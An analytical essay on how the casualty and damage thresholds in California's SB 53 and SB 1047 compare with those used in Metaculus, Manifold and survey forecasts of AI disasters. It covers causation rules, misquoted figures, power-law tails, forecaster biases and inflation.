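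Officials may find different questions informative than superforecasters thinking about extinction do. If a legislator would vote for mandatory audits whether the risk was 1 percent or 10 percent, learning which it is would not change that vote. But a forecast that moved from 4 to 6 percent could be very useful to a legislator who would support audits only above 5 percent.

Forecasts that depend on a policy are closer to what a legislator needs. The Forecasting Research Institute includes them in its work, according to its *About FRI* page. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, argues for tracking how expectations about policies change over time. Two questions could use SB 53's figure as the threshold for harm by 2032, one assuming that California requires audits by 2028 and the other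 assuming that it doesn't. Forecasts of 4 percent with audits and 6 percent without would suggest that audits might help. They wouldn't prove it, because the state might require audits only after a frightening incident, which would raise the forecast with audits even if audits worked.

There is much less evidence that officials use forecasts like these. The conditional trees study measured what superforecasters would learn and did not observe anyone making policy. In the statement TheWrap quotes, Newsom justified his order by citing federal inaction and AI executives' own calls for regulation. The three legislators KTVU quotes cited the agents' behavior. These statements give no sign that a forecast using SB 53's figure, or any other, influenced the decisions, though public statements are a poor guide to what staff read in private.

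## Does a shared figure make forecasts comparable across platforms?

Users of Metaculus and Manifold were already forecasting AI disasters of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before California or New York put such figures into law. For example, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about an event that causes "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B 2021 USD in economic ...". In an early reading, 135 forecasters gave a median of 75 percent and a mean of 64 percent. The mean was lower because some forecasters gave much lower probabilities than the rest.

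Metaculus also has a companion question that differs only in its threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Its early forecast was 25 percent, from 36 people. By about October 2025, its forecast had risen to 40 percent and the other question's to 80 percent, according to the related questions listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). The companion question then had 41 forecasters, so a few people changing their minds could account for its 15-point rise.

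Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* combines $1 billion and 100 lives differently. Its creator, Oleg Eterevsky, counts each death as $10 million and adds it to the other damage. Traders can bet on each year from 2025 to 2030. On 30 October 2025, when 71 people had traded, prices implied a 25 percent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 54 percent by the end of 2028 and 71 percent by the end of 2030. In July 2025, the implied chance rose by only 2 points when the end date moved from 2028 to 2029, then by 16 points when it moved to 2030. Nothing obvious explains the jump, so it probably reflects thin trading.

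Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, published a set of AI forecasting questions in 2024, and someone copied one of them to Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. It asks how many thousand deaths, or how many billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within a three-day period by 2027. Market prices implied a 15 percent chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but only three people had traded, so this is little more than their opinion.

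The most recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's forecast was 35 percent, far below those of the other two groups. The institute's post doesn't mention SB 53, so the resemblance to the law's figure of 50 may be a coincidence.

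| Question | Threshold | Forecast | Date of forecast | Who forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction before 2032 (Metaculus) | 100 deaths or $1 billion, in 2021 dollars | 80% | About October 2025 | 141 forecasters |
| Its companion (Metaculus) | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, in 2021 dollars | 40% | About October 2025 | 41 forecasters |
| AI incident by the end of 2030 (Manifold) | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | 71% | 30 October 2025 | 71 traders |
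| Carlini's question, by 2027 (Manifold) | 1,000 deaths or $1 billion within three days | 15% | Undated | 3 traders |
| AI-driven event by the end of 2050 (survey) | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% and 70% | May to June 2026 | Experts and superforecasters |

Questions with the same number can concern very different events. The question by dschwarz and will_aldred also used $1 billion, but it required an infrastructure disaster in a G20 economy, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025. Its forecast was about 1 percent before it resolved to no in January 2025. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has the same death toll as the Metaculus companion question, but its creator has said that deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars can accumulate toward the total over several years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Its probability was 73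 percent, with six traders.

Question writers also disagree about how much damage to pair with a given death toll. SB 53 pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties, while Carlini pairs it with 1,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute pairs $100 billion with 50 deaths. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's expert survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same $100 billion and more than 1 million deaths as examples of catastrophic harm. These figures imply $2 billion per death in the institute's question and $100,000 in the MIT survey. Two platforms that share only a dollar figure may therefore be asking about quite different kinds of disaster.

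### Questions that cite the laws

No question on Metaculus or Manifold appears to use SB 53's figures as its threshold. The closest is a Manifold market on whether an AI would cause $500 million in damage by the end of 2026 if SB 1047 became law. The amount matches the bill's damage test, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the market's condition was not met.

Other questions name a bill without using its harm figures. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) asked whether the bill would be enacted by October 2024, and its 118 forecasters ended at 1 percent. A Manifold market asks whether a federal statute will override the main provisions of SB 53. In Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models*, the creator copied the bill's definition of a covered model into the criteria, then closed the market without a yes or no answer after the veto. Users of these platforms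 are evidently willing to work with statutory language. But a question that depends on a bill becoming law can end without an answer if the bill fails, whereas one that borrowed only the $500 million damage figure could have stayed open after the veto.

It is harder to say whether anyone has taken figures from the original RAISE Act, because both of its numbers, 100 and $1 billion, were already in use.

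### Four disasters under three sets of rules

The table below shows whether each disaster would reach SB 53's figures and the thresholds in the two best-known platform questions. For this comparison, we assume that an AI system clearly caused each disaster in a single incident and that the listed losses were the only ones.

| Disaster | SB 53's figures | Metaculus malfunction question | Manifold $1 billion market |
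|---|---|---|---|
| 60 serious injuries, no deaths | Yes | No | No |
| 90 deaths and $200 million in damage | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1.05 billion in property damage in 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| $1.5 billion in lost business income, no clear property loss | Probably no | Yes | Probably yes |

SB 53's figures and the Metaculus question give different answers in all four cases. These cases are all close to a threshold, so the table doesn't show how often the answers would differ in practice. A disaster with 5,000 deaths, for example, would pass every test.

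The 60 injuries count under SB 53 because its casualty test includes serious injuries. Metaculus counts only deaths, and Eterevsky assigns a monetary value to deaths but not to injuries. The victims' medical bills and lost earnings might qualify as economic damage, but they would have to average almost $17 million per victim to reach $1 billion. If the questions use the same rules on AI and causation, a consistent forecaster can't give 100 deaths a higher probability than 51 casualties, because any event with 100 deaths also has at least 51 casualties.

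With 90 deaths and $200 million in damage, the result depends on whether the writer keeps the two tests separate or adds them together. SB 53 keeps them separate, but 90 deaths are enough to pass its casualty test. The event falls short of both thresholds on Metaculus. On Manifold, it passes:

90 × $10 million + $200 million = $1.1 billion

If D is the number of deaths and L the other losses, the two rules are:

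Metaculus: D ≥ 100 or L ≥ $1 billion (in 2021 dollars)

Manifold: L + $10 million × D ≥ $1 billion

Any event that passes the Metaculus rule also passes the Manifold rule, but some events pass only the Manifold rule. For example, an event with 99 deaths and $900 million in losses would fail on Metaculus but pass on Manifold, where it would count as $1.89 billion.

For the property damage in 2027, the difference is inflation. SB 53 uses nominal dollars, so $1.05 billion exceeds its figure in any year. The Manifold market doesn't name a price year either. The Metaculus question uses constant 2021 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by more than 5 percent in 2022 alone, so $1.05 billion in 2027 is worth less than $1 billion was in 2021. But damage on this scale would probably also close businesses and require emergency spending. Those costs also count as economic damage and could easily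 push the total past the Metaculus threshold.

The lost business income might come from an AI agent that disables a payment network for two days without destroying any data. SB 53 requires "damage to, or loss of, property". Income that a shop expected but never received is hard to describe as property it has lost, though a lawyer could argue that some of the shop's contracts are intangible property. Lost income is much easier to describe as economic damage, and $1.5 billion is enough to cover inflation since 2021. Eterevsky's examples of qualifying incidents include a significant outage of a service such as Gmail, so he would probably count lost income too.

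This difference may affect forecasts more than the other three. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how a major AI harm event might arise, the most common answers were AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Both can stop a great deal of business while damaging little property. Forecasters who expect such events should therefore give a lower probability to an event that meets SB 53's damage test than to one that causes the same amount of economic damage.

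### Falls in share prices

SB 53 also excludes any loss in the value of equity. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Technology companies then lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, about 1,000 times SB 53's damage figure. Nobody was hurt, no equipment broke and the model worked as its developer intended. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the exclusion, none of that loss counts toward the law's damage figure.

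The Metaculus question would also stay at no, because there was no malfunction. If a question counted share prices, its forecasters would be predicting investor sentiment as much as disasters.

Manifold has a looser version of the exclusion. Eterevsky doesn't count a fall in a company's share price after its AI says something embarrassing, or a temporary crash that soon recovers, like the "flash crash" of 2010. But he excludes market swings only "generally", so he might count a lasting collapse caused by an AI trading system, which SB 53 would exclude.

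One reason to leave out falls in share prices is that including them can count the same loss twice. If an AI system wrecks $600 million of equipment at a factory, the owner's shares may fall by $600 million because the equipment is gone. Adding the two would give $1.2 billion, which is above SB 53's figure, although only $600 million of value has disappeared. However, if customers permanently leave a company after an AI agent steals their data, much of the harm may show up only in the company's share price, and SB 53's damage test would not count it.

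### Different rules about cause

In the table of test cases, causation was assumed, but the questions also differ on what an AI system must have done. The Metaculus question requires a system to behave unexpectedly. It excludes harm from a system following human orders and harm that resulted from people's negligence in monitoring it. On Manifold, Eterevsky told a trader that it would be "a clear YES" if people had failed to check the AI as often as their contract required. He would also count a disaster that a person told an AI to cause, as long as the AI did the planning.

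Eterevsky's treatment of weapons is closer to SB 53's. He would not count an ordinary bomb that terrorists built with ChatGPT, because they could have followed a manual, but he would count a new type of bomb that the model invented and that made a much bigger explosion. SB 53 also excludes information that is available elsewhere, but its weapons provision would not cover a new conventional bomb.

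Human review can also change the answer. In Carlini's question on Manifold, deaths from the collapse of an AI-designed bridge count if no human reviewed the design, but not if an engineer reviewed it and signed it off, because the engineer is then at fault.

These differences make it risky to read similar forecasts as agreement. The Manifold market stops at the end of 2030, a year earlier than the Metaculus question. Its price rises from 62 percent for 2029 to 71 percent for 2030, which implies a chance of about 24 percent during 2030 if nothing has happened by then. If the same rate applied in 2031, the total would be:

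0.71 + 0.29 × 0.24 ≈ 0.78

Manifold's forecast of 78 percent is close to Metaculus's 80 percent. Manifold's threshold is easier to reach, and its rules on negligence and human orders count more cases, so its forecast should be higher if both groups judge the risk the same way. But Eterevsky excludes simple single-purpose systems such as speech recognition, which should lower the forecast. The two groups may agree about the risk, or the differences between the rules may mask a disagreement.

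### Misquoted figures

Writers who mean to use the same legal figure may still use different numbers, because published summaries of SB 53 often misstate it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the casualty test as "more than fifty deaths", leaving out injuries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes serious injuries but changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", and "more than $1 billion" to "at least $1 billion". CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the test as "death or injury of 50 or more people", omitting the requirement that injuries be serious. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* states the casualty figure correctly.

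Changing the threshold to "50 or more" will hardly ever alter a result, but leaving out injuries, or including minor ones, easily could. Suppose a chemical release kills 8 people, seriously injures 30 and gives 100 others a cough and sore eyes. That is 38 casualties under the act, too few to meet its casualty threshold, but 138 under CalMatters' wording, which is enough.

The Future of Privacy Forum also changes the definition's structure by listing the harm and the act's three routes to harm as four alternatives joined by "or". A question based on that list could resolve to yes if a model briefly escaped its developer's control, even without casualties or damage.

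Two writers could therefore cite SB 53 in good faith, one relying on Brookings and the other on CalMatters, and publish questions that call for quite different forecasts. Readers seeing the same law named in both would probably blame the forecasters for the gap. A third writer, working from the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis, would still use the figure of 100.

### What agreement on the figure would achieve

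At present, it is often impossible to tell why two forecasts differ. The experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey said that, if a major AI harm event did occur by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Combining this with their overall forecasts gives a rough probability for the period that the Metaculus question covers:

Experts: 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16 percent

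Superforecasters: 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 18 percent

The forecast on Metaculus was 80 percent. Multiplying medians in this way is imprecise, but the imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points. The institute's threshold for deaths is half that of Metaculus, which should make its forecast higher, but its damage threshold is about 100 times as large, which should make the forecast lower. Metaculus users may expect many AI failures that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. They may also have a broader idea of what counts as an AI malfunction, or be more pessimistic than the institute's panel. The published forecasts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

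If both platforms had used SB 53's figures and wording, the size of the disaster could not explain a gap between their forecasts. Any remaining gap would have to come from the rules about AI and causation, the deadline or the forecasters. Readers could check the rules and the deadline by comparing the two sets of resolution criteria. If those matched too, the gap would reflect differences between the forecasters, which is usually what people want to know about when they compare platforms.

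Some of that last difference would come from how each platform combines its users' forecasts into one number. The early Metaculus forecast, from 135 people, had a median of 75 percent and a mean of 64 percent. Two platforms asking an identical question could therefore differ by 10 points even if their users held much the same range of views.

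## How much does it matter where the cutoff falls?

Even if every platform adopted SB 53's figure, each forecast would give only the probability of a disaster with more than 50 casualties, which is one point on the exceedance curve. How much the threshold matters depends on how steeply the curve falls near it.

For many kinds of disaster, a simple formula known as a power law describes that fall fairly well. Let L(x) be the expected number of events of size x or more during the period a question covers. If we know this number for some reference size x₀, then

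L(x) = L(x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−a)

where a is the tail exponent. When a is 1, doubling the size halves the expected number of events. A lower exponent means a slower fall, and so relatively more very large events.

The expected number can exceed 1, so it isn't yet a probability. If events happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one is

P(x) = 1 − e^(−L(x))

Suppose forecasters give a 10 percent chance of an AI incident with at least 100 deaths. The expected number of such incidents is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Lowering the threshold to 50 deaths multiplies this number by 2^a, where a is the exponent. With an exponent of 1.4, it becomes 0.105 × 2.64 ≈ 0.278, which gives a probability of 24 percent. The probability is 19 percent with an exponent of 1 and 16 percent with 0.7. The table extends the example to other thresholds.

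| Threshold | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 50 deaths | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| 100 deaths | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 deaths | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 deaths | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Choosing a cutoff of 50 rather than 100 therefore adds 6 to 14 percentage points to the forecast in this example. That is far smaller than the gap of more than 60 points between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The same arithmetic applies to SB 1047's $500 million and SB 53's $1 billion, which also differ by a factor of two. Misquoting "more than 50" as "50 or more" changes the forecast by about a third of a percentage point when the exponent is 1.

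The effect of halving the threshold also depends on the starting probability. If 100 deaths had a probability of 1 percent, 50 deaths would have a probability between 1.6 and 2.6 percent. If 100 deaths had a probability of 80 percent, as on Metaculus, halving the threshold would raise the forecast to between 93 and 99 percent, a smaller proportional increase because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

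The formula assumes that events are independent, which is a simplification. One flaw in a widely used model could cause several disasters in the same month. If events cluster in this way, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same expected number.

### Published exponents

Many researchers publish the exponent for events of exactly a given size, which is 1 more than a, the exponent for events of at least that size. A published value of 2.4 therefore often means a = 1.4. All the exponents below are values of a.

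The best-known estimates for terrorism come from *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007), which covers 10,878 attacks since 1968 that killed or injured at least one person. It estimates an exponent of 1.38 for deaths and 1.48 for deaths and injuries combined. The second estimate is closer to what SB 53's casualty test counts, and it applies from 47 casualties upward, just below the law's figure.

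The exponent varies much more for industrial accidents. In *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016) found an exponent of 0.81 above 100 deaths for a category of miscellaneous accidents in a global disaster database. *Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency* (2025) gives exponents for four Chinese industries, from 1.55 in coal mining to 2.92 in construction. A gas explosion can kill a whole shift of miners, whereas most fatal construction accidents involve a fall or a falling object and kill one person.

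Exponents for financial losses and cyber incidents are generally lower. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates about 0.55 for the dollar damage from nuclear accidents. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) finds 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach, based on 956 breaches. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims to identify more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several organizations. It measures size by the number of victims because insurance payouts, with their deductibles and limits, are a poor record of the full economic loss. Its exponent is 0.74, so an incident ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare.

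| Kind of event | Measure of size | Exponent a | Forecast at half the size, if the original is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Dollar damage | 0.55 | 14% |
| Data breaches | Records lost | 0.7 | 16% |
| Cyber incidents with several victims | Organizations affected | 0.74 | 16% |
| Miscellaneous accidents worldwide | Deaths | 0.81 | 17% |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths | 1.38 | 24% |
| Terrorist attacks | Deaths and injuries | 1.48 | 25% |
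| Coal mining accidents, China | Deaths | 1.55 | 27% |
| Hazardous chemical accidents, China | Deaths | 2.16 | 38% |
| Construction accidents, China | Deaths | 2.92 | 55% |

None of these exponents is known to fit AI incidents. No known AI incident in 2026 exceeded SB 53's figures, and estimating a tail takes many large events. Clauset and colleagues fitted their exponent for deaths to 547 attacks. AI incidents involving pathogens, hacked power grids and hospital dosing errors are also likely to have different exponents, and a mixture of power laws with different exponents is not itself a power law. At the largest sizes, most incidents would be of the type with the lowest exponent. Even cyber losses differ widely by type, according to *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021).

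An exponent can also change as a technology and its safety rules develop. Wheatley and colleagues report that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median damage from a nuclear accident fell to less than a third of its earlier level, but the tail became much heavier. By contrast, *Power Law Behavior and Self-similarity in Modern Industrial Accidents*, which covers 1903 to 2012, describes a marked rise in the exponent in the last years of the data, meaning that a smaller share of accidents were very deadly. AI is changing fast enough that an exponent estimated from this decade's incidents might not fit the next decade's.

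Some forecasters expect a curve with quite a different shape. In 2024, members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. One put the chance of superintelligence within the decade at about 40 percent. The same forecaster gave a 70 percent chance of a million deaths if it arrived, counting AI-powered wars, and 20 percent if it didn't:

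0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40 percent

If most of that probability comes from wars or takeovers that would kill far more than a million people, the curve could be nearly flat between 100 deaths and a million. Moving the threshold from 100 to 50 would then hardly change the forecast. Other members' estimates were as low as 1 percent, and the group's combined figure was 10 percent.

Even with plenty of data, the shape of a tail is hard to establish. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed historical death tolls and found that a power law might fit them, but that curves with thinner tails could fit equally well. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the probability that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the one on New York in September 2001.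 A power law gave up to 35 percent and a log-normal distribution gave 11 percent, although the data could not distinguish between them. The curves disagree most far beyond the bulk of the data. Moving a threshold from 100 to 50 is a much smaller change, so the choice of curve usually matters less.

### What a single cutoff discards

A question based on SB 53 resolves No if an AI incident causes 49 casualties, just as it would after a year without incidents. It resolves Yes whether an incident causes 51 casualties or 50,000. Someone who learns only the resolution can't tell the two cases within each outcome apart, although they have very different implications for public safety and for the next forecast.

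If death tolls follow a power law, the exponent determines how far a toll is likely to exceed the threshold when a question resolves yes. Among events with at least 50 deaths, the median toll is 50 × 2^(1/a), where a is the exponent. This is 82 with an exponent of 1.4, 100 with 1 and 135 with 0.7. The chance that such an event kills at least 5,000 people is 0.16 percent with an exponent of 1.4 and 4 percent with 0.7, a 25-fold difference.

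For exponents of 1 or less, the average size of a qualifying event is mathematically infinite. Real losses have a limit, but a few huge events can still outweigh all the others combined. The Fukushima disaster alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total damage in Wheatley and colleagues' list of 174 nuclear accidents. A yes-or-no record of which years had an accident above a fixed dollar amount would hide most of that loss, because it would count 2011 the same as any other qualifying year.

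A "no" resolution also discards information. With an exponent of 1, we should expect ten incidents with at least five casualties for every one with at least 50. If a year had five incidents that each caused at least five casualties but fewer than 50, a forecaster would have good reason to raise the estimate for a larger one, but the question would resolve the same way as if nothing had happened.

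### Disputes near the line

Many qualifying events will probably be close to the threshold, since smaller disasters are more common than larger ones. If the exponent is 1, a third of events with at least 40 casualties have fewer than 60. The share is a quarter if the exponent is 0.7 and 43 percent if it is 1.4. If counts are uncertain by 20 percent in either direction, it could be unclear whether a substantial fraction of the events with at least 40 casualties qualify.

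Death tolls are often uncertain. The conflict data that Chatterjee and Chakrabarti used include separate low, high and average estimates for some events. If an AI incident had a low estimate of 45 casualties and a high estimate of 70, the choice of source would decide a question that used SB 53's threshold. The uncertainty would matter much less to an analyst fitting a curve. Official sources differ slightly on how many people died in New York in the September 2001 attacks, but Clauset and Woodard's estimates hardly changed when they repeated their analysis with other reported totals.

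A dollar total can fall just as close to the cutoff. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.02 billion in losses from the 2024 cyberattack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. An estimate 3 percent lower would have put the attack below $1 billion. The answer to a question about economic damage would then depend on which estimate the question's writer accepted.

The way a question divides harm into incidents can matter as much as the way it counts victims. The database that Clauset and colleagues used defines an attack as one target in one city on one day, so it lists the September 2001 attacks as three events. A question that followed this rule would split a coordinated attack into separate incidents, and SB 53's single-incident wording probably does the same.

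### Why rare events say little about forecasters

A high threshold also makes it slow to find out who forecasts well. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance each year of an incident above the figure, and another gives 3 percent. After ten years without one, the evidence favors the first forecaster by

(0.99 / 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 to 1

which is almost nothing. It would take about 113 uneventful years to favor the first forecaster by 10 to 1. A single yes would favor the second by 3 to 1, but if either forecaster is right, one may not come for decades.

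If the threshold is a tenth as large and the exponent is 1, both forecasters should expect ten times as many events, and ten years without any would favor the first forecaster by nearly 8 to 1. But this tests their views of smaller incidents, and someone who judges those well could still be wrong about large ones if the exponent changes between the two sizes.

Henderson and colleagues ran into the same shortage when they studied cyber losses. They started from a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, whose compiler had set the cutoff at $800 million to include as many as possible. Only six happened in the last decade, too few to fit any curve, so the researchers added smaller incidents from insurance claims. This assumes that small and large incidents belong to the same distribution. As support, they show that all four known catastrophes in their claims data were among the ten incidents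 with the most victims.

### Do people respond to the numbers in a question?

Experiments on judgment give reason to doubt that forecasters will notice the threshold and adjust for it properly, as the calculations so far assume. In a 1993 study, *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were almost the same despite a hundredfold change in scale: $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

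That study measured how much people valued an outcome, not how likely they thought it was. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes a closer comparison, an experiment in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers asked some forecasters whether the Assad government in Syria would fall within three months, and others whether it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40 percent for three months and 41 percent for six. Superforecasters gave 15 and 24 percent. If the risk were constant over time, 40 percent over three months would imply 64 percent over six, and 15 percent would imply 28. The superforecasters made most of this adjustment, and the ordinary forecasters made almost none of it.

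The list of possible answers can also affect forecasts. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen varied how they divided the same set of possibilities into categories. People's probabilities leaned toward an equal share for each category. Fox and Clemen attribute this to people starting from equal shares and then adjusting too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

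A yes-or-no question has two categories, so an equal share is 50 percent whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 500. Imagine a forecaster whose answer is one-fifth this starting point and four-fifths actual belief. If the forecaster believes the chances are 5 percent for 50 deaths and 0.5 percent for 500, the answers will be:

50 deaths: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14 percent

500 deaths: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5% ≈ 10 percent

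A tenfold difference in belief has shrunk to a 1.4-fold difference. The weights are invented, but any pull toward 50 percent will flatten the lower part of the curve.

Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number people have just seen, could further narrow the gap between forecasts for low and high cutoffs. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. A threshold of 1,000 deaths might similarly make forecasters imagine larger AI disasters than a threshold of 50 would, so that 1,000 deaths seems easier to reach than it otherwise would.

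None of these experiments asked for the probability of disasters of different sizes, so they can't show how large the effect would be for AI questions. The two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions offer a rough check. In October 2025 the forecasts were 80 percent for 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and 40 percent for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The first forecast implies 1.61 expected events and the second 0.51, about a third as many. With an exponent of 1, the second forecast should have been about 15 percent if the death threshold usually decided the result, and under 1 percent if the damage threshold did.

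The exponent would have to be about 0.5 to produce the actual forecasts if deaths usually decided the result, or 0.2 if damage did. Both are lower than any exponent in the table of published estimates. The forecasters may have paid too little attention to the threshold, or they may expect AI disasters to be unusually large. The forecasts alone can't show which, because different people answered the two questions. Someone could test this by randomly assigning members of one group to a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths. If those given the 100-death threshold forecast 10 percent, and those given the 50-death threshold forecast about the same rather than 16 to 24 percent, inattention would be the likelier explanation.

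Experienced forecasters sometimes deliberately adjust for the size of the cutoff. One Samotsvety member, estimating the chance of an American civil war with more than a million deaths in a year, started at 2 or 5 percent and went down to 0.5 percent because the death toll was "a huge threshold". Another lowered a forecast about war for the same reason. Both were commenting on a single, very high cutoff, and no comparison group was given a lower one. A forecaster who adjusts for a million deaths may not adjust for the difference between 50 and 100.

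### If every cutoff is arbitrary

A defender of SB 53's figure can reply that any other number would be just as arbitrary. The power law partly supports this. Clauset and colleagues stress that small and large attacks lie on the same line, with no size at which a new kind of event begins. Cyber insurers have had years to find a natural boundary and still use several cutoffs. Henderson and colleagues mention industry cutoffs of $250 million and $500 million in insured losses, and of $800 million and $1 billion in economic losses.

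Even without a natural boundary, some thresholds are more useful than others. A threshold of five casualties will produce more yes resolutions than one of 50, so we will learn sooner which forecasters are accurate. Forecasts at a threshold of 5,000 are more informative about the disasters that account for most of the expected harm when the power-law exponent is low. Neither purpose gives a particular reason to choose SB 53's figure of 50.

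The stronger defense of using a public figure is that it stops people from choosing a number to suit the answer they want. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly argue that the limits AI companies set for themselves may prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that if nobody has justified a number rigorously, interested parties can push for a different one, such as a higher death toll that makes their own systems seem less risky.

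Even a partial limit on the writer's choice of threshold can help a good deal. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1, a writer free to choose any threshold from 10 to 1,000 deaths could get a forecast anywhere from 65 percent to 1 percent without anyone changing their mind about AI. A writer limited to 50 or 100 deaths, the two numbers in the recent laws and bills, could get only 19 or 10 percent.

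## How quickly does inflation change what a dollar threshold measures?

At 3 percent inflation, $1 billion loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years. If the threshold stays at $1 billion, the damage from an AI system destroying a data center might fall below it in 2026 but above it in 2036, because rebuilding the same data center would cost more. SB 1047, SB 53 and the Metaculus question on AI malfunctions each treat inflation differently.

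The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, provides that from 1 January 2026 the dollar amounts in its definition of critical harm, including the $500 million damage threshold, "shall be adjusted annually for inflation to the nearest one hundred dollars". The adjustment would have followed California's consumer price index. The same adjustment would have applied to the $100 million and $10 million training costs that helped determine which models the bill covered.

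SB 53 has no such clause. The definition in AGORA's copy gives "one billion dollars" without a price year, so the figure is in nominal dollars and stays the same until the legislature amends it. The Metaculus threshold is in constant 2021 dollars, so it rises with prices in nominal terms.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 271.0 in 2021 and 313.7 in 2024. By 2024, the Metaculus threshold had therefore become

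$1 billion × 313.7 / 271.0 ≈ $1.16 billion

Another two years at 3 percent would bring it to about $1.23 billion in 2026. The table continues all three treatments at that rate.

| Threshold | Damage needed in 2026 | Damage needed in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, if enacted | $515 million | $597 million |
| SB 53 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Metaculus malfunction question | $1.23 billion | $1.42 billion |

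These differences can already change a forecasting question's answer. For example, the $1.02 billion estimate for the CDK Global attack is about $880 million in 2021 dollars, which is below a $1 billion threshold.

### The arithmetic of erosion

If prices rise at a rate i each year, the share of its original value that a fixed dollar amount keeps after t years is

1 / (1 + i)^t

| Years | Real value of $1 billion at 2% | At 3% | At 5% |
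|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $906 million | $863 million | $784 million |
| 10 | $820 million | $744 million | $614 million |
| 20 | $673 million | $554 million | $377 million |

The same formula shows how long an indexed $500 million would take to overtake a fixed $1 billion. The indexed amount has to double, which at 3 percent takes

ln 2 / ln 1.03 ≈ 23 years

If California had enacted both bills, SB 1047's inflation-adjusted threshold would have started at half of SB 53's fixed threshold and passed it in about 2049. At 5 percent inflation, this would have taken only 14 years.

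A lower real threshold lets in smaller events, and the tail exponent determines how many more of them there are. If the real sizes of losses follow the same distribution as before, the expected number of qualifying events grows by a factor of (1 + i)^(a × t), where a is the exponent. Ten years at 3 percent raise prices by 34 percent. With an exponent of 0.7, the expected number grows by

1.34^0.7 ≈ 1.23

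or 23 percent. A forecast of 10 percent would become 12 percent although nothing about AI had changed. With an exponent of 1, it would become 13 percent.

Forecasters can allow for inflation when answering a single question, because they know the deadline and can predict inflation fairly well. Inflation is more likely to mislead readers who compare answers across a question series. If forecasters give 10 percent in 2026 and 12 percent in 2036, each time for the following five years, a reader could easily conclude that AI had become more dangerous, even if the increase came only from inflation lowering the threshold's real value.

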